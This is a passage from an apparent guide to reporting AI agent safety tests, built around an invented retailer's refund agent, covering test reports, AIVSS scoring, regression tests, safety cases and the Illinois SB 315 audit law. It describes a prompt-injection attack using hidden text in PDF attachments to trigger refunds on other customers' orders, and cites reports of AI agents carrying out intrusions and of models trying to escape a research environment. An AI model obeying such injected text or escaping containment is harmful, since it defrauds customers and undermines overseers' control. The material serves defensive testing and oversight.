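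Combining these kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one of them, but Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the gain is usually modest. They also found that people tend to combine evidence informally and unconvincingly. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, lets others challenge the reasoning. If the evidence still falls short of the requirement, Littlewood and Strigini say the honest choices are to deploy the system with limited confidence, to accept a less strict requirement, at least at first, or not to deploy it. For the retailer, a less strict requirement could mean letting the agent refund up to £50 without approval, instead of £200, until it has a longer record.

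## Reporting the results

The invented retailer now has results from its attacks, fault tests, stop drills and restore drills. Most of the report's readers did not see those tests, so the report has to describe what the testers did as well as what they found.

### What a reader needs

The table lists the details that let an outsider judge the prompt injection tests and the drills.

| Item | Entry in the invented report |
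|---|---|
| System | The agent's release number, model version, instructions, tools, permissions and filter settings |
| Risk list | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2026 edition |
| Environment | An isolated copy with a fake payment system; some stop drills ran on the live fleet |
| Attacker | Two people for three days, plus a program that sent variants overnight; they had read the agent's instructions but could write to it only by email |
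| Trials | 30 versions of one attack, ten times each |
| Success criterion | The payment records show a refund on an order that the sender did not place |
| Attack success rate | 6 of 300 before the fix and 0 of 300 after it, with 95 per cent intervals |
| False positives | 2 of 300 genuine claims before the fix and 11 of 300 after it |
| Stop and recovery | All eleven override latencies, the time to recover, the data lost and the effects left over |
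| Not tested | Photographs, forged sender addresses, an outage of the approval service |

Readers need the fourth row to interpret a clean result. Two people finding nothing in three days is weaker evidence than several hundred competitors finding nothing in a month. Testers should record these details as they work, because settings are hard to reconstruct later. The Japan AI Safety Institute's red-teaming guide makes record keeping a separate step before reporting.

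The OWASP AI Exchange calls for reports to include the steps to reproduce each finding and how often it recurs. It also calls for them to include which layers of the system the team tested, how deeply and with how many attacks. The layers are the model's reasoning, the tools, the infrastructure and the messages between agents.

The last row of the table follows the Exchange's rule that "coverage gaps are findings". An untested route into the agent gets its own entry, with an owner and a date, just as a successful attack does. Otherwise, readers tend to assume that the agent withstood any risk the report leaves out. The report should also distinguish "not tested" from "not applicable". For the retailer's agent, the ninth risk is not applicable, but hidden instructions in the photographs customers send are not tested, because nobody has tried that attack.

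### One finding, written badly and well

A poor report on the invented agent might contain this entry:

> Passed LLM01.

The entry doesn't give the edition, the attacks or the meaning of "passed". It would be equally true after one email or 10,000. A useful version is longer:

> Prompt injection through PDF attachments (LLM01:2026) remains open. Testers hid text in a PDF requesting a refund on another customer's order, and sent 30 versions to the isolated copy, ten times each. Six of the 300 attempts produced a wrong refund (2 per cent; 95 per cent interval 0.9 to 4.3), five of them from one version. After developers moved the refund limit to the payment gateway, none of 300 attempts succeeded (upper bound about 1 per cent, for these attacks only), but the number of genuine claims wrongly blocked rose from 2 to 11 in 300. When the mail server was down, the gateway accepted an address supplied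 by the model, and 6 of 300 attacks succeeded. The payments engineer will remove this fallback. Nobody has tested photographs or forged sender addresses.

An engineer could repeat this test from the entry and the saved attack files. The entry also shows that the fix had a drawback and that the finding is still open despite 300 clean trials.

### The controls on one page

Managers may read only one page, so each result on it should appear beside its main limitation.

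| Control | Invented result | Limit of the claim | Owner of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Blocked 252 of 300 attack emails | One type of attack, in PDFs only | Security engineer |
| Refund limit | Rejected all 15 wrong requests | With the mail server down, it let 6 of 14 through | Payments engineer |
| Idempotency keys | No double refunds on 200 orders, despite stale data | Customers complained again after one minute, not after weeks | Payments engineer |
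| Approval queue | Held a genuine £250 claim | Nobody has tested it with the approval service down | Refunds manager |
| Stop switch | Median override latency of 390 seconds in eleven drills | Too few drills to estimate the slowest responses | Operations manager |
| Refund reversal | Kept or recovered £34,200 of £36,000 | Staff must cancel in bulk before refunds settle, and cannot recall emails | Finance manager |

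Where the retailer has set a target, the page should show it beside the result. To interpret the stop switch's result, for example, readers need to know that the retailer's £10,000 loss limit allows only 100 seconds. The full report should name a person as each owner and give them a deadline.

### Scoring severity

Security teams usually rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw from 0 to 10. The score depends on how easily an attacker can reach and exploit the flaw, and how much that harms the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems. It doesn't account for whether the flawed program can plan, remember or spend money without supervision.

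OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adds this to the CVSS score. The current version is v0.8, which came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). An assessor starts with the flaw's base score *B* from CVSS version 4.0, because scores from version 3.1 are not comparable. The assessor then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, which add up to *F*. The final score is

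(*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*.

The agent's capabilities thus add part of the difference between the base score and 10. *T* is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has a working exploit and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1 if the controls are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong, meaning the team has validated them and they hold under real conditions. Scores of 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are High and 9.0 or above are Critical.

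Suppose the hidden-text flaw in the invented agent has a base score of 6.9, because anyone can send an email and each success makes a limited change to the payment records. The agent gets 1 for autonomy, since it pays refunds up to £200 alone, 1 for taking instructions in ordinary language and 1 for keeping memory between sessions. It gets 0.5 each for its tools, its use of context, its variable behaviour and the difficulty of tracing its decisions. It gets nothing for switching identities, working with other agents or modifying itself. *F* is therefore 5. The testers have a working exploit, so *T* is 0.97, and the score before mitigation is

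6.9 + 3.1 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 8.4.

| State of the refund limit | *M* | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the harness, where the attacker can supply the address it checks | 1.00 | 8.4 | High |
| In the gateway, with the unsafe fallback | 0.83 | 7.0 | High |
| In the gateway, after developers remove the fallback and testers confirm the fix | 0.67 | 5.6 | Medium |

The second row depends on testing an attack and an outage together. A team that had run only attacks might have claimed strong mitigation and reported 5.6.

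The score looks more precise than it is. If a second assessor gave the agent 0 instead of 0.5 for its use of context, the 7.0 in the second row would become 6.9, and the finding would drop from High to Medium. OWASP tells users to ignore differences within a band but to act on differences that cross into another band, so they would have to act on this debatable half-point. OWASP also warns against averaging scores, because the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10.

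The formula multiplies a strongly mitigated flaw's score by 0.67, so the flaw can never score above 6.7 out of 10, however bad the harm. All ten of OWASP's worked examples assume weak mitigation, and seven are rated Critical and three High, although their base scores range from 2.1 to 9.4. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work.

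AIVSS is most useful when a flaw has a low base score but the agent raises it a lot. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant. The flaw alone scores 2.1, but the assistant's memory and freedom raise it to 7.1. OWASP concludes that the owner should restrict the assistant, because patching the flaw would barely lower the risk.

None of the ten factors measures whether staff can undo the harm, which is one of the four criteria the AI Exchange uses to rank findings. A refund that staff can still cancel gets the same score as one that has settled. The score also leaves out how often the attack worked, how many trials the team ran and how much each success costs, so the retailer should print all of these beside it.

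### Turning findings into regression tests

To turn a finding into a regression test, testers save the attack, the starting records, the settings and the program that detects a successful attack. The invented finding should lead to two kinds of test, because it involves both the model and ordinary code.

The first kind of test runs without the model. A script submits a refund request to the gateway for an order that the sender did not place, once with the mail server working and once with it switched off. The gateway should refuse both times. The test takes seconds, so it can run after every code change.

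The second kind sends the attack emails to the whole agent and needs many runs. If the old fault came back and 2 per cent of attacks succeeded again, a single email would miss it 98 times in 100. The team would need 149 emails for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one successful attack. It can send these overnight and include extra copies of the version that caused five of the six wrong refunds.

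According to NeuralTrust, OWASP's red-teaming manual also uses successful attacks to inform defenders' monitoring rules. For the invented agent, a rule could raise an alert whenever the model supplies a customer address that differs from the one the mail server recorded. It would alert staff to some of the attempts that the gateway blocks.

A finding should be closed only after someone other than the developer who made the fix has repeated the original attacks, tried new variants, broken whatever the fix depends on and measured the false positives again. If the retailer accepts a fault instead of fixing it, the report should record who accepted it, why, and when that person will review the decision. A later change to the model or the gateway should reopen the question.

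### Different readers, and what to withhold

According to NeuralTrust, the scoring in OWASP's manual is meant to help testers explain their results clearly to executives, engineers and compliance staff. In the invented case, engineers need the attack files and logs. Executives need to know that a runaway fleet could cost £39,000 in the median time it takes to stop it, what an automatic stop would cost, and which decision they have to make. Auditors need enough of the original records to recalculate the figures, and the plan the team wrote before testing, so they can check whether anyone changed the pass criterion afterwards. Customers mainly need to know whether the agent could expose their data or money, and how to complain.

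All four versions should use the same numbers. If executives read "no successful attacks" while engineers read "6 of 300 during an outage", the executives may approve a release that the evidence does not support.

The retailer should not publish details that would help an attacker, such as attack text that still works, the route to its payment gateway or the exact level at which an alert goes off. An attacker who knew that an alert goes off at 105 refund requests in five minutes could stop at 104. Publishing the attacks would also spoil them as tests, since developers could tune a model or filter to those exact words.

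Secrecy can also hide embarrassing results, so the public version should state how many findings it leaves out and how serious they are. An auditor can then compare the full report with the public one. Attack success rates, numbers of trials and untested areas rarely need to be secret.

### What readers can check in public reports

Several documents from 2026 show how much a report's format matters. The table compares what an outsider can check in some of those used in earlier sections.

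| Document | What a reader can check | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's injection results for Claude Opus 5 | The numbers of scenarios and attacks, and how success grows from one attempt to 15 | That the simulated tasks resemble the reader's own |
| Anthropic's review of its July incidents | The scale, at six runs out of 141,006, and the intrusions themselves, which the affected organisations can confirm | That the search found every case |
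| AISI's incident report | The rate, at ten runs out of 122 | That AISI classified the agents' actions correctly |
| OpenAI's August account of the Hugging Face incident | The date of its alert against Hugging Face's earlier public disclosure | What its internal warnings showed and how staff handled them |
| METR and Redwood's August investigation | Whether its account agrees with OpenAI's | The counts of about 1,200 agents and 700 attackers |

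The Opus 5 results are the easiest to use for comparing models because they state the number of attempts. They include models from OpenAI and Meta, but a competitor published those figures. A buyer should therefore look for the same measure in those companies' own system cards. Publishing numbers also lets outsiders challenge the wording around them, as Simula did with Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.

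The incident reports are better evidence of how controls fail in practice because they describe real warnings and delays. OpenAI's account is more credible because it includes details that reflect badly on the company, such as staff letting the activity continue after the June alert. METR and Redwood provide a second account. However, the number of agents that took part presumably comes from logs the public can't see, so readers can compare the two accounts but can't do their own count.

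Published targets are weaker evidence than either. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. Readers would need the times of actual alerts to know whether the company meets this target. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, explains that teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to escape its research environment. To judge the containment from these tests, readers would need the numbers of attempts and escapes.

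### Test results in a safety case

A safety case sets out the argument that a system is safe enough, so readers don't have to work out for themselves whether it is from a list of results. The practice comes from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

The invented retailer might claim that a runaway fleet cannot cost it more than £10,000 in wrong refunds, because the gateway's cap of 18 refunds a minute and the automatic stop together limit the loss to £9,000. Its evidence would be a test of the cap and timed drills of the stop. Setting out the argument shows that it assumes monitoring receives the count of refund requests promptly. If that count arrived 20 minutes late, the fleet could pay another 360 refunds, worth £72,000. The retailer would have to make the gateway hold refunds whenever monitoring falls behind, and test that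 change, before repeating the claim.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes using similar arguments much earlier, while a model is still in training. Developers would have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The paper treats a full safety case as an aspiration, because new abilities make it harder to argue for the safety of AI models as rigorously as for that of aircraft or nuclear plants.

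According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, the proposal covers how developers train the model to behave, how they contain it and how they monitor it. A colleague who did not help write the case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security weakness, every run that depends on the case pauses under a prepared plan.

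The dissenting report is the part most worth copying, and the retailer could add one at little cost. Someone assigned to challenge the £10,000 claim would probably have asked about late monitoring data. OpenAI's scheme still relies heavily on employees to judge the company's own work, although the proposal would give auditors enough access to verify the safety case and would make the findings of serious incident investigations public. By November, OpenAI's post listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

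### Audits in Illinois from 2028

California and New York rely mostly on what large developers disclose about themselves. Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, makes Illinois the first US state to require annual outside audits of these developers (Hunton, *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move towards independent verification.

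The audit duty applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028 they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and a summary and redacted report must be published within 30 days, according to a guide by the technology supplier Carahsoft. Summaries of the law differ on what the authorities receive. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says full reports go to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, while Hunton says the shared reports are summarised and redacted. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million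 for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms can already do the work. But two competent auditors could still disagree about how much testing is enough. Auditors also measure a developer against its own framework. The law lists the topics that the framework must cover, including outside evaluation and incident response, but a developer that sets easy thresholds might comply without being especially safe.

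The law does not cover the invented retailer, because it trains no frontier models. Its harms are also far too small to count as a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. If the retailer rents its model from a covered developer, it will be able to read that developer's published audit before renewing the contract, but it will still have to test its own payment gateway.
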